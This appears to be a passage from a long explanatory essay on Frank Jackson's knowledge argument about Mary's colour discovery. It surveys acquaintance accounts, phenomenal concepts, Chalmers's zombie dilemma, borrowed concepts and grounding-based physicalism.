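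The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a more general problem. Russell wanted acquaintance to be the foundation of all other knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains that foundational knowledge doesn't depend on anything else a person knows. Sellars argued that if acquaintance requires concepts, it isn't a foundation, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could give anyone a reason to believe something. Duncan says philosophers are still arguing about this. Livingston, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, traces a similar problem back to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s. He finds it very plausible that acquaintance exists but thinks nobody yet has a good account of it.

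Conee needs acquaintance to be only a kind of knowledge that Mary gains without learning a truth, not a foundation for anything. Knowing a smell or a taste seems to be a fair example. But the more his supporters stress that this knowledge involves no judgement, the less it looks like the discovery that made Jackson's story interesting.

### After the tomato has gone

If knowing what red is like is the same as experiencing it, the knowledge should end when the experience does. Pitt accepts this. He says that when Mary is neither seeing puce nor imagining it, she doesn't know what it looks like, though she may be able to know it again whenever she likes. On his view, people who say that she still knows are speaking loosely, as they are when they say that a sleeping man believes that five plus seven is twelve. Pitt admits in a footnote that this is a startling claim to raise so late.

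Pitt's view has the odd consequence that Swamp Mary, whose brain the lightning rearranged, doesn't know what red is like until she imagines it. He can agree with Alter that she is in much the same position as other people, but he concludes that none of them knows what red is like except while seeing or imagining it.

Most people would say that they know what pineapple tastes like even when they haven't eaten or thought about any for weeks. Grzankowski and Tye therefore say that people can *sustain* their acquaintance with a quality. Grzankowski had recently tried Marmite for the first time and found it nothing like the salty, beefy taste he expected. He still knows the taste because he can recall and imagine it, and is confident that he would recognise it. A person who can no longer recall, imagine or recognise the taste of a favourite childhood sweet has lost acquaintance with it, even if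 they remember liking the sweet. These are the abilities on Lewis's list. Grzankowski and Tye agree with Lewis that they are important, but think that they preserve Mary's acquaintance with red and are not what she learns.

Cath considers a similar division, in which acquaintance explains what people know during an experience and abilities explain what they know afterwards, and he notes that Conee's view allows for this. But supporters of the ability hypothesis would probably object that Conee has confused an experience, which is an event, with knowledge of it, which is a lasting state. Nemirow also suggested that when Conee took away Mary's imagination, he may have taken away the knowledge he wanted her to have. Cath isn't persuaded, because he thinks Nemirow mainly points out that imagination and this knowledge normally go together.

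The idea of sustained acquaintance is a better answer to the complaint about events, because the knowledge is then a single relation that begins with the experience and outlasts it. However, it makes the case of Swamp Mary harder to deal with. She has all the abilities that sustain acquaintance, but she has never seen red, so she has no acquaintance to sustain. Grzankowski and Tye would have to say that she doesn't know what red is like, or find another way for acquaintance to begin.

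### Whether meeting red teaches Mary a truth

A defender of Jackson can accept nearly everything Conee says about acquaintance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alter for the reply that becoming acquainted with a quality lets Mary also learn that certain experiences have *this* quality. If she couldn't have known this before, she learns a new truth, and acquaintance is only how she learns it.

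Conee would say that Mary could already have known it by pointing to someone looking at a tomato. But this would only put her in the same position as the Mary with the cerebroscope. Cath, following Tye, finds it intuitive that knowing "*that* is what it is like" about another person's experience is very different from knowing it about one's own.

As Cath points out, Conee could use Stoljar's two readings to say that Mary lacked only knowledge of the experience, not the answer to a question. But then it is hard to see what she had always been wondering about. Conee might say that she had only *wanted* to see red, as someone who has read about Lake Balaton might want to go there. Some people who have read a lot about a place do only want to go there, but Mary seems to find something out.

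Pitt's position is weaker than Conee's here. He accepts that once Mary has seen puce, she can know that *this* is what puce looks like, and that she couldn't have known this by acquaintance in her room. He denies only that this counts as knowing what puce looks like. But Jackson's argument doesn't depend on that phrase, and Nida-Rümelin advised the argument's defenders to stop using it. If Mary gains new propositional knowledge, whatever it is called, a physicalist has to explain how this is possible. Pitt says the knowledge may be about a purely physical property, and he may be right. But then he relies on the idea that Mary can know an old fact in a new way, which Conee had hoped to avoid.

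### What physicalists have to explain

Even if Mary learns no new truth, Conee's fourth step raises the question of why people can apprehend one physical property most directly by having it. Neurologists can study most physical properties of a brain process equally well in their own brains and in other people's. In a 1999 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Gertler argued that a property dualist can explain this difference and a physicalist can't.

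A physicalist might answer that when people attend to an experience, the experience itself becomes part of their thought about it, so nothing stands between the thought and the experience. In her later chapter, Gertler quotes the philosopher Joseph Levine's objection. Levine agrees that one physical state could contain another, but says it isn't clear why this should make anyone *aware* of the state inside, since the liver contains plenty of states that nobody is aware of.

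According to Gertler, the physicalists Katalin Balog and Robert Howell grant that physics can't explain acquaintance, but deny that this counts against physicalism, which is a claim about what exists, not about what people can explain. Before her release, Mary can apparently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which tomatoes look green to people. A dualist says that this world is possible and that Mary rules it out as the actual world when she sees red. Balog and Howell say that it only seemed possible, because people can't deduce what they know by acquaintance from what they know through physics.

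Gertler calls this an error theory because it implies that the way people are acquainted with their experiences misleads them about how those experiences relate to their brains. Howell calls his own concession "a rather significant admission". It saves physicalism only for people who already have other reasons to believe it. Similarly, a dualist's claim that nobody could ever explain how souls work would do little to support dualism.

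Dualists may not be much better off, though. If phenomenal red is a non-physical property of Mary's experience, one can still ask why having the property makes her aware of it. Livingston says philosophers on both sides face the problem of acquaintance.

Howell put the difficulty as a dilemma in an earlier article, *The Knowledge Argument and the Implications of Phenomenal Knowledge*. If physics can fully explain acquaintance, Mary should have known all about it in her room and find nothing surprising when she leaves. If she is surprised, she has learned something about what it is to be acquainted with red. The natural reply is that knowing all about a state is different from being in it. A doctor can know all about fevers without having one. But this reply works only if Mary can be in the state without learning anything about it, which Alter denies.

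Howell also suspects that other physicalists can't avoid the problem, because their replies depend on acquaintance too. He considers the proposal that Mary's new knowledge is like knowing where "here" is or which person "I" am. When she sees a rose, she can think "this" about her experience for the first time. But if she sees another rose of exactly the same colour a few seconds later, she can think a new "this" without making a second discovery. And if she went back to her black and white room for good, she would have no experience of red to call "this", yet she would still know more than she did at the start. So her discovery must depend on something besides the word "this", and Howell thinks it is probably a special relation that people have to their own states by being in them. If so, objections to acquaintance are also objections to most forms of physicalism that allow Mary to learn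 something.

### Acquaintance as a reason for belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter argued in 1990 that Mary gains a new relation of acquaintance to the quality of seeing red, and with it new factual knowledge. They held that what a person believes depends partly on how that person is acquainted with the things the belief is about. Mary's new acquaintance with the quality therefore lets her form beliefs about it that differ from her old ones, even though the quality is the same.

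The Encyclopedia treats Grzankowski and Tye as holding the same view, but they differ in thinking that Mary needs no new type of thought. In 2009, having given up his earlier explanation in terms of phenomenal concepts, Tye defended acquaintance as the answer to Jackson. He and Grzankowski now describe that 2009 theory as a mixed one in which acquaintance was only one component. In their joint paper they accept that knowing what it is like to see red requires knowing an answer to a question, which Conee's hypothesis alone can't explain. They also believe that Mary can learn any concept by talking to other people, so no answer is out of her reach, but she lacks the right reason for believing one.

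In one version of the story, Mary has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only black, white and grey. On her thirtieth birthday the lenses dissolve, and she looks at something red and thinks, "This experience is amazing." Machines record her face and brain. Someone then gives her new lenses and wipes the event from her memory. Later she watches the recording, believing it is a live call with a friend. The person on the screen says that the experience is amazing, and Mary, who trusts her friend, points at the screen and agrees.

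Mary has now had the same thought twice about the same experience, and she was right both times, but she knew what red was like only the first time. Grzankowski and Tye say this is because she first based the belief on her own acquaintance with red, and later on what someone told her. Acquaintance alone isn't enough, because if Mary were looking at red without paying attention and thought on a whim that seeing red is amazing, she wouldn't know what it was like.

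They don't claim that everyone who uses the phrase "what it is like" is asking for an answer that rests on acquaintance. They think people insist on such an answer only in discussions like Jackson's. Suppose a nervous volunteer is about to see red for the first time, and his friends have told him that it is like having terrifying hallucinations. Mary, who hasn't seen red either, can reassure him that it is a lot like seeing orange. Her colleagues could quite naturally say that she knows what it is like.

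One objection is that other kinds of knowledge don't work this way. Someone who knows that Jerry ate the cake knows who ate it, whether they saw him do it or heard about it later. Grzankowski and Tye reply that knowing what something is like has more in common with knowing how to do something. In an example they borrow from Berit Brogaard, Tim has read everything about skiing but can't claim to know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes. They suggest that he then knows the same truths as before, but on the basis of his own skiing.

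The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because Tim has also learned to ski. Nobody would be impressed if he had only acquired better reasons for believing what was in his books. One might similarly suspect that acquaintance alone explains Mary's progress, but the mislabelled paint shows why her belief matters too. Someone who is acquainted with green and thinks it is red doesn't know what it is like to see red, and acquaintance alone can't correct the mistake.

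### From theory to acquaintance

Mary therefore does go from theoretical knowledge of red to acquaintance with it, but this is only part of what happens to her. Dualists can also accept this description. Gertler says most of them already explain Mary's case by acquaintance, so the description can't by itself be a reply to Jackson.

The acquaintance view fits Marianna best, since she was acquainted with blue while she was still wrong about how the sky looks to other people. Mary already knows the theory of colour vision, so when she sees a tomato she can conclude at once that tomatoes have always looked like *this* to everyone else. She needs acquaintance to think this in the way she now does, but the thought is a belief about other people, and it is either true or false. A physicalist still has to explain how this belief can be new to her if she already knew the fact that makes it true.

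## The view that Mary learns an old fact in a new way

Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is a planet. Both are Venus, so there is only one fact, that Venus is a planet. But a person who has thought of Venus only as the bright body visible before sunrise knows this fact in one way, and may later come to know it in another. Most physicalists think something similar happens to Mary.

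Let N be the brain state that people are in when they see something red. In her room, Mary believes that seeing red is brain state N, and if physicalism is true she is right. When she sees a tomato, she thinks "Seeing red is like *this*". According to the physicalist, "this" and "N" stand for the same property. So when she concludes that tomatoes have always looked like this to other people, her belief is new, but it is made true by a fact she already knew, that these people were in N.

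Physicalists who take this line agree with Jackson that Mary gains propositional knowledge. They also agree with Conee that she becomes acquainted with red, but they think this matters because it lets her form a new concept, and new beliefs that use it. Terry Horgan, one of the first to suggest this, wrote in 1984 that once Mary has seen a colour, she can have, remember or imagine the experience and think of a property she already knew about as "that kind of property".

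### What the new concept has to be like

Her new concept is a phenomenal concept. If people can form such concepts only by having the relevant experience, as most philosophers think, this explains why Mary couldn't have had her new belief while she was in the room.

Howell points out that physicalists can't answer Jackson just by saying that Mary lacked a phenomenal concept of red. Suppose that Mary, like Marianna, had seen a red slide without knowing which colour it was. She would have a phenomenal concept of red as well as all her scientific knowledge, but she still couldn't deduce that people in brain state N have an experience like *this*. Physicalists therefore add that phenomenal concepts are isolated from scientific ones, so that someone who has both cannot tell by reasoning alone that they apply to the same thing.

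They also have to show that a purely physical creature could have such concepts, because otherwise Mary's new concept would itself be evidence against physicalism.

If physicalists can do all this, they can also explain, as those who appeal to acquaintance do, why Mary only seems to rule out a possibility when she sees a tomato. Because the concepts are isolated, she couldn't have ruled it out by reasoning. But it was never a real possibility, just as Venus could never have both been a planet and not been one.

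### Four accounts of phenomenal concepts

In *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, Tye noted wide agreement that physicalists should defend themselves by appealing to phenomenal concepts. He added, "There is, alas, no agreement on the nature of phenomenal concepts."

Brian Loar published the best-known account in 1990. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, illustrates it with a cactus. Someone who knows no botany may learn to recognise a certain sort of cactus and think of it as "one of those", while a botanist may think of the same sort in terms of a theory. They have two concepts of one sort of plant, and the first is a recognitional concept. Loar held that phenomenal concepts are recognitional concepts of experiences. After Mary has seen red, she can recognise the experience when she has it again. A physical property of the experience triggers her recognition,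 and her concept refers to that property.

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau criticises recognitional accounts of how people think about things they perceive, such as a bird in the garden. On these accounts, a concept refers to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it, so nobody can recognise anything wrongly. Someone who mistakes a visiting bird for the one that nests in the hedge would have a concept that covers both. Papineau proposes that the concept refers to whatever it has the function of collecting information about, which is normally the thing that gave rise to it. Loar could say the same about concepts of experiences.

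The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder objection from Joseph Levine, who doubts that triggering can explain how the look of red is present to Mary's mind when she thinks about it. Smoke triggers a smoke alarm but is not present to the alarm in that way.

The quotational account is an attempt to explain this presence. To talk about a word, people can put the word itself between quotation marks. In a 2002 book, Papineau suggested that people think about experiences in a similar way, using thoughts of the form "the experience: —", in which the gap is filled by an experience they are having or one they recreate in imagination. Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) defends a closely related view, which she calls the constitutional account. She notes that it doesn't matter which neurons make up a thought about water, as long as the thought is connected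 with water in the right way. But when people think about a pain they are having, the pain is part of the thought, and that is why the thought is about pain. On this account, Mary couldn't think about red in the new way before her release because she had no sample of the experience to think with.

Papineau later abandoned the quotational account, partly because it seems to rule out some true thoughts. Suppose Mary has seen a rose and is now looking at a white wall. She can truly think, "I am neither having that experience now nor imagining it." But if she can use her new concept only while having or imagining the experience, this thought would be false whenever she had it.

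Balog avoids this problem by holding that only thoughts that apply the concept to one's own present experience have to contain a sample. Thoughts about past experiences, or about other people's, depend on these but don't contain samples themselves. This seems reasonable, but it means that most of Mary's thoughts about red will contain no sample, so Balog also has to explain how they stay connected with the experience. Papineau now treats phenomenal concepts as special cases of the concepts people use to think about birds and other things they perceive. He suggests that perceiving something stores a pattern in the mind, which becomes active again when the person encounters the thing again or imagines it.

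John Perry's account is simpler. He compares Mary's discovery with thoughts such as "Today is Sunday". When she thinks that seeing red is like this, "this" is a demonstrative (a pointing word) that refers to a physical property of her current experience. Howell challenged this kind of account with the example of a second rose of exactly the same colour.

Chalmers adds two objections to the idea that Mary's new concept of red is just a "this". First, he could know every objective fact and still not know that he is David Chalmers, but someone else with the same knowledge would have nothing corresponding to find out about him. Anyone else who knew all the physics, however, could still be ignorant of what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. Second, Mary learns something when she attends to her experience and thinks that *this* state is *such-and-such*, where "such-and-such" expresses her new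 concept of red. If that concept were just another "this", she would be thinking that this is this.

Another question is how Mary's experience is presented to her when she points to it in thought. Someone who points at a table may be thinking of it as the next table on the left. If Mary thinks of her experience by how it feels, the physicalist has used the feeling to explain the concept, when the concept was meant to explain what is special about the feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Janet Levin nevertheless sees no need to "embellish" the simple demonstrative account. Balog quotes her as advising physicalists to reject the claim that the quality has to be present to the thinker, because that claim rests only on intuitions they have already explained away. Her position is consistent, but most physicalists accepted that Mary learns a truth because of these same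 intuitions.

Robert Stalnaker objected in 2008 that Perry had explained the wrong part of Mary's progress. Perry's examples resemble the moment when Marianna finds out which colour is the look of the sky, but the puzzle about what seeing a colour is like arises earlier, when she first sees the colours. Stalnaker suggested that Mary learns information that nobody can detach from the context in which they have it. In his example, a bomb disposal expert points at the ground and says that a bomb buried there will explode within five minutes unless they defuse it now. According to Stalnaker, someone who was not present cannot know what she said, even if they know the bomb's exact coordinates and the time it will go off.

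Stoljar replied that someone who was not there could not even entertain the expert's thought, whereas Mary can wonder in her room whether seeing red is the way she later finds it to be. This reply works only if Mary can have that particular thought before she sees red. Nida-Rümelin thinks that Marianna could not ask which colour the sky looks until she had seen the slides. If Nida-Rümelin is right, Mary in her room is more like the absent person than Stoljar allows. A defender of Stalnaker would still have to explain why Mary can keep her new knowledge when she returns to her black and white room, while the expert's audience cannot keep what they knew in terms of "there" and "now" once they go home.

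### Whether two ways of knowing need two properties

The comparison with Venus may help Jackson more than it helps physicalists. Someone who knows Venus as the morning star and as the evening star knows it through two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If the comparison holds, Mary knows N through one property when she does neuroscience and through another when she sees a tomato. She can't already have known that N has this second property, because then she could have connected the two ways of thinking about N while still in her room. So the second property seems to be non-physical, in which case the physicalist has explained away one non-physical property by introducing another.

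Howell makes the same point with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can. Superman is Clark Kent, so in one sense she learns an old fact. But she also learns many new ones, such as that Clark carries spandex in his briefcase. Howell and Alter propose a general principle, "Disguise Depends upon Ignorance", according to which people fail to recognise an old fact in a new guise only if they were ignorant of some other fact or made a mistake in reasoning. Mary reasons perfectly and knew all the physical facts, so by this principle there must be a non-physical fact that she didn't know.

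Stephen White developed the objection from two properties in detail in 2007. Chalmers's version relies on a theory of meaning that associates each concept with a rule for what it picks out, depending on how the actual world turns out. For example, "water" picks out whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes and rivers, so people had to investigate to find out that it was H2O. On his theory, if Mary cannot tell by reasoning that her phenomenal concept and her scientific one refer to the same thing, the two concepts must have different rules. Different rules correspond to different properties, so the physicalist has to say what property corresponds to the rule for the phenomenal concept.

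Loar answers that phenomenal concepts refer directly, without using any further property. According to Byrne's *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, physicalists of this sort think that most concepts refer by way of accidental features of things, as the concept of water does by way of being liquid, transparent and drinkable. Something else could have had these features, so a liquid could seem just like water without being water. But nothing could feel exactly like pain and not be pain. Loar took this to mean that when people think of pain by how it feels, the property they are thinking about is also the property by which they think about it. He held that this property is physical.

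Ned Block answers by distinguishing two things that philosophers call a "mode of presentation". A metaphysical mode is a property of the thing a person thinks about, while a cognitive mode is a feature of how the person represents it. Block thinks that Mary gains a new cognitive mode but no new metaphysical one. Similarly, someone who can read "7" but not "VII" may not realise that two pages give the same number, even though the number has the same properties on both pages.

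A defender of Jackson will reply that this reader is ignorant of a fact about Roman numerals, as Howell and Alter's principle predicts. That is true, but Mary can know every fact about how her brain would represent red and still be unable to represent it that way herself. The physicalist claims that Mary's case is an exception to the principle. Howell and Alter support the principle with ordinary examples, which can't rule out an exception for people's thoughts about their own experiences. But the physicalist should be able to explain why there is an exception, and the explanation has to be physical.

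### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no explanation of this sort can succeed, whatever special feature a physicalist attributes to phenomenal concepts, such as referring directly or containing samples of experience. The physicalist needs physics to explain why people have concepts with that feature, and needs the feature to explain people's epistemic situation. A person's epistemic situation, in Chalmers's sense, is which of their beliefs are true, justified or substantial discoveries.

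The argument uses zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to human beings but have no experiences. Chalmers doesn't assume that zombies are possible, only that people can conceive of them without contradiction, which most physicalists who use this strategy accept. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Either people can conceive of physical duplicates of themselves whose concepts lack the special feature, or they cannot.
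2. If they can, then physics does not explain the feature, because all the physics could be the same without it.
3. If they cannot, then the zombies they conceive of have concepts with the feature.
4. But these zombies are not in the same epistemic situation as human beings.
5. So in that case, the feature does not explain the epistemic situation of human beings.
6. Therefore, either physics does not explain the feature, or the feature does not explain people's epistemic situation.

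Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Chalmers supports it with Zombie Mary, who leaves a black and white room and looks at a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things together, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she has no conscious experience, so she makes no discovery like Mary's. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious. When humans have this argument, the one who says "Yes, we are" is right, but it would be odd to say that the zombie who says so is right too. Balog had suggested in 1999 that a zombie who talks about its "consciousness" is referring to one of its brain states and may be telling the truth.

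The quotational account illustrates the dilemma. Chalmers imagines an engineer building a system that can embed one of its own internal states in a larger representation of the form "that state: —". The system would presumably know that it is in that state. But if the engineer replaced the state with a different one that did the same job, we would have no reason to expect the system to notice. It would not know what the state is like in itself, which is what Mary learns. If the engineer starts with a *conscious* state, the system might well have this knowledge, but then the account takes consciousness for granted. Chalmers calls theories that physics can explain "thin" and theories that assume something about consciousness "thick". He classifies Perry's as thin and Loar's as thick.

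Howell describes Papineau's reply that Mary is enlightened by having the experience and the concept, not by studying them in her room. But Zombie Mary also goes into new physical states when she sees a tomato, so Papineau has to say either that she is enlightened too or that Mary's states include something Zombie Mary's lack. According to Chalmers, Papineau holds that a zombie made of silicon would have knowledge much like a human being's. Chalmers thinks that anyone who says this is no longer imagining a zombie, but a creature with some other sort of inner life.

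Murillo-Lara objects that zombies fail to share people's epistemic situation simply because they lack a kind of mental state that people have. If sharing that situation requires having all of people's psychological attributes, zombies can't be used to test what phenomenal concepts explain. Chalmers could accept this explanation, since he too thinks zombies know less because there is less for them to know about. But a physicalist then has to explain Mary's discovery partly by her experience, not only by the structure of her concepts.

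Balog accepts both halves of the dilemma and denies that they threaten physicalism. On her account, the special feature is that phenomenal concepts contain the experiences they refer to. She thinks people can describe this feature in physical terms, as one brain state containing another, or in phenomenal terms, by mentioning what the experience is like. Physics explains the feature only under its physical description, and the feature explains Mary's discovery only under its phenomenal description. But if physicalism is true, both descriptions describe the same fact.

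Nobody can deduce the phenomenal description from the physical one, so a gap remains between them. Balog says physicalists should expect this, because it is another case of people thinking about something physical with phenomenal concepts. The isolation of these concepts explains this gap in the same way as it explains the gap between brain states and experiences.

Chalmers thinks this sort of explanation is circular. If physicalists already have reasons to think that a gap in explanation is not a gap in nature, he says, they don't need phenomenal concepts to answer Jackson. If they have no such reasons, a second gap just gives them more to explain. Balog replies that Chalmers argues in a circle too, because he assumes that gaps in explanation are evidence of gaps in nature, which is the principle her account was meant to undermine. She concludes that the argument ends in a stalemate, and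 that the only way to choose between physicalism and dualism is to compare how simple each theory is and how much it explains overall.

Chalmers and Balog disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers argues that phenomenal concepts provide no support for physicalism, but he says his dilemma doesn't show that physicalism is false. Balog claims only that physicalists can use phenomenal concepts to consistently resist the arguments against them, which she accepts doesn't refute dualism. This stalemate is a better result for physicalists than for Jackson, who set out to refute them. But it leaves them without the kind of explanation astronomers could give anyone for why "the morning star" and "the evening star" name one planet.

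### Whether only human beings need two concepts

Balog's explanation depends on the isolation of phenomenal concepts. Howell asks whether this isolation is necessary or just a fact about human beings. If it is just a fact about human beings, physicalists have explained why humans cannot deduce what red is like from physics, but not why it seems that no creature could, however its mind worked.

Yetter-Chappell tries to show that the isolation is not necessary. She describes an agent who has complete physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, and whose wiring lets her work out immediately which experiences go with which physical states. Yetter-Chappell argues that this agent knows these truths by reasoning alone, so most physicalists are wrong to think that such truths can be known only through observation. Alter would probably ask, as he did about RoboMary, whether the agent has deduced the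 answers or whether her makers have built them in.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physicalist can say the truth about red follows from physics by reasoning alone, but only someone with the right concepts can follow the reasoning. Mary could not follow it in her room, even if someone who had seen colours could, because she has never seen them and so lacks the concepts. This reply to Jackson would be more ambitious than the one most physicalists give, and it would need a real example of the reasoning, which Dennett also did not provide when he described a deduction of 4,765 steps.

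### Whether seeing red reveals what it is

People drank water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. If Mary's new concept of red is like the ordinary concept of water, she can use it without knowing the nature of what she is thinking about, and the physicalist can say that she studied that nature in her room.

Many philosophers think that nothing about what an experience is like is hidden from the person who has it. Philip Goff argued in 2017 that the old-fact reply fails if this is so. He calls a concept transparent if it reveals the nature of what it refers to. If Mary's phenomenal concept of seeing red is transparent, she learns the nature of seeing red when she sees a tomato. But if physicalism is true, she already knew its complete nature, and so, in Goff's words, "there ought to be nothing more she can learn".

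Physicalists can reply by denying that the concept is transparent. Balog prefers to distinguish two senses in which an experience might reveal its nature. In one sense, the nature of seeing red remains hidden from Mary, because she doesn't learn that the experience is a physical state by attending to it. In another sense its nature is revealed, because what the experience is like is essential to it, and she now knows what it is like by having the property itself in mind. Block, as Balog reports, says that acquaintance doesn't reveal the essence of an experience under *all* the ways of thinking about it.

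This distinction seems to describe fairly what people learn by looking at a tomato, but it leaves Goff with a further question. If what seeing red is like is essential to the experience, then someone who knew the experience's complete nature while in the room should have known what it is like too. One physicalist answer is that the nature of the experience is physical, but no one can fully understand it without a phenomenal concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Tye in 1995 and calls it surprising. On this view, Mary's textbooks could state every physical fact about seeing red, and there would still be one she could not fully understand by reading them.

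### Concepts that Mary could borrow

Tye gave up phenomenal concepts in 2009, when he and Derek Ball each argued that no concept requires a person to have had a certain experience. They relied on social externalism, the view that people's concepts depend partly on the community whose language they speak. For example, someone who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But his mistaken belief is about arthritis, so he must have the concept, even though he understands it badly. He gets it from doctors and other people who know more.

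Mary could borrow the concept of red experience in the same way. In Howell's example, she might think in her room that what it is like to see red is probably nothing like what it is like to feel hungry. Someone outside who is hungry and looking at a rose could agree with her. After her release, Mary could look at the rose and say "I was right!" She could be right only if she has now confirmed the same thought she had in the room, and this seems to require that she used the same concept both times.

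If Ball and Tye are right, Mary gains no new concept when she leaves her room, so a new concept cannot explain her progress. Ball thinks the knowledge argument fails too, because it also depends on there being thoughts that Mary couldn't have in the room. If she can think in the room that seeing red is like this, perhaps she could even know it there, for instance because someone reliable told her.

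Physicalists and dualists can both object that borrowing a word is not the same as knowing what it means from one's own experience. Alter answered Ball and Tye in 2013 by distinguishing having a concept from mastering it. The man with the sore thigh has the concept of arthritis because he defers to people who understand it better, such as rheumatologists, who have mastered it. Alter agrees that Mary may have had the concept of red experience in her room, but says she masters it only when she leaves. If mastery requires having had the experience, there is still something she couldn't get from her science.

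Howell adds that even if borrowed concepts let Mary know what red is like because someone told her, she would not have deduced it from physics, so the non-deducibility claim would still hold. He also thinks that when people master a concept they had only borrowed, they normally do so by learning a new fact, as the man with the sore thigh does when he learns that arthritis is a disease of the joints. If Mary is like him, she too learns a new fact, and Jackson's argument works as well if she masters a borrowed concept as it did if she gains a new one.

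However, the man could have found his missing fact in a medical textbook, whereas Mary has read all the textbooks. This difference is some reason to doubt that she masters her concept in the way he masters his. A physicalist can say that she masters it by becoming able to think of N through her own experience, and that she learns no new fact. A dualist can say that she needed her own experience because no textbook could contain the missing fact.

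## Whether a new kind of knowledge needs a new kind of fact

A fact that no textbook could contain might still be a physical fact. Jackson used "physical" both for what Mary can learn in her room and for what physicalists think the whole world is like. Several philosophers reply that these are different things. They think Mary's case shows a limit on what people can learn from instruction, and that this limit isn't evidence of anything non-physical.

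### What people can learn from books

Crane, who is not a physicalist, thinks Jackson's argument is sound but does physicalism no harm. He asks what the facts Mary can learn in her room have in common. She can learn physics, chemistry and neurophysiology there, and presumably a completed scientific psychology. Crane then supposes that dualism is true and that scientists have discovered laws about irreducibly mental properties. Mary could read about these laws in black and white too, and she still wouldn't learn from them what red looks like. Lewis had made a similar point about lessons in parapsychology.

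So the facts in Mary's textbooks needn't be about physical things. According to Crane, what they have in common is that people can learn them without having had any specific kind of experience, which he calls "book-learning". If "physical fact" only means a fact that can be learned this way, a physicalist can agree that some facts are not physical.

Crane adds that philosophers use the word "fact" in two ways. For Gottlob Frege a fact was a true thought, which people can learn and pass on, while for the early Wittgenstein it was a piece of reality. Mary learns a new fact in Frege's sense when she sees red. But physicalism is a claim about reality, and people can have many different true thoughts about the same piece of it. So Crane dislikes the slogan that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Astronomers learned something new when they discovered that the morning star is the evening star,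 and it would be odd to call this a new way of knowing that the morning star is the morning star.

He once thought that Mary's discovery was like finding out where one is, but has changed his mind. In Perry's story, Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the leaking bag, and then realises that he is making the mess himself. An observer who knew every objective fact would know exactly what Perry had found out, although she would be wrong if she thought "I am making a mess". She could also predict that Mary would say "This is what red looks like". But if she had never seen red herself, she wouldn't fully know what Mary had found out.

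Crane concludes that people can get some knowledge of truths only by having a specific kind of experience. This is too strong if Swamp Mary knows what red looks like, but he could say instead that people can't get this knowledge from books.

One needs another premise to get from here to dualism. Howard Robinson, who published a similar argument about a deaf scientist in the same year as Jackson, assumes that the vocabulary of physical science can express the nature of any physical thing. Crane replies that Robinson needs this vocabulary to express the *entire* nature of any physical thing, and physicalists don't have to accept that it can. Alternatively, one can assume, as Goff does, that seeing red reveals the entire nature of the experience, though Goff accepts that the knowledge argument can't establish this.

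### Two senses of "objective"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some philosophers who think that Jackson refuted objectivism instead of physicalism. Objectivism is the view that an objective description of what exists can be complete, so no one needs a particular type of experience to understand any aspect of reality. In Howell's version of the argument, Mary had all the objective information before she left her room but understood more about the world afterwards, so objective information isn't enough for a complete understanding.

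Howell and Jesper Kallestrup combine this conclusion with physicalism. They hold that every fact is either physical or necessitated by facts about the smallest physical things, but people can understand some of these facts only by having certain experiences. Howell calls his view subjective physicalism. In the version Crane favours, a completed physics would refer to every property, including what it is like to see red, but it wouldn't provide every way of understanding those properties.

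Nagel thought that physical facts are objective, in that creatures with quite different senses can all understand them. If being objective is part of what "physical" means, a fact that only people who have seen red can understand isn't physical, and subjective physicalism contradicts itself.

Sam Coleman replied in 2022 that "objective" can mean two things. Calling a property objective may mean that any creature with good enough senses and intelligence could in principle understand it, or that creatures could understand it without any specific kind of experience. Coleman uses Fred, who sees an extra colour, to show that a property can be objective in the first sense but not the second. Presumably nobody can understand Fred's extra colour without seeing it, but anyone who received his optical system could understand it as well as he does. Coleman argues that physicalists need physical properties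 to be objective only in the first sense. If so, Mary's need to see red doesn't count against physicalism.

This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. But a dualist's non-physical qualia seem to pass the same test, because anyone with the right eyes and brain could come to know them. Physicalists still need another reason to call the look of red physical.

### Physical facts that no lecture can convey

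In the early 1930s Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, defined physicalism as the view that every sentence can be translated into the language of physics. Owen Flanagan later distinguished physicalism about language from physicalism about what exists. Linguistic physicalism, in his terms, is the view that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. Metaphysical physicalism is the view that there are no non-physical things, properties, relations or facts. Flanagan allowed that Mary's case might refute linguistic physicalism, but he thought it did not count against metaphysical physicalism.

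In a related argument from 1998, Alter argued that nobody had established an assumption Jackson needs, that people can learn every physical fact through instruction. Jackson's only support for it was his remark about the Open University. That remark suggests that black and white lectures can convey whatever lectures can convey, but some physical facts may be impossible to convey in any lecture.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if physical facts are not simply those that physical vocabulary can express, it becomes hard to say what makes them physical. Moran (2023), in *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument*, proposes an answer that uses the idea of grounding. One fact grounds another if the other obtains in virtue of it. For example, the fact that people are revelling grounds the fact that there is a party going on. Moran's reply to Jackson goes like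 this:

1. The narrowly physical facts are the fundamental ones, which a completed basic physics would reveal.
2. The broadly physical facts are those that the narrowly physical facts wholly and fully ground.
3. What it is like to see red is a broadly physical fact.
4. In her room, Mary can know every narrowly physical fact without knowing this one.
5. So when she sees red she learns a new fact, and the new fact is physical.

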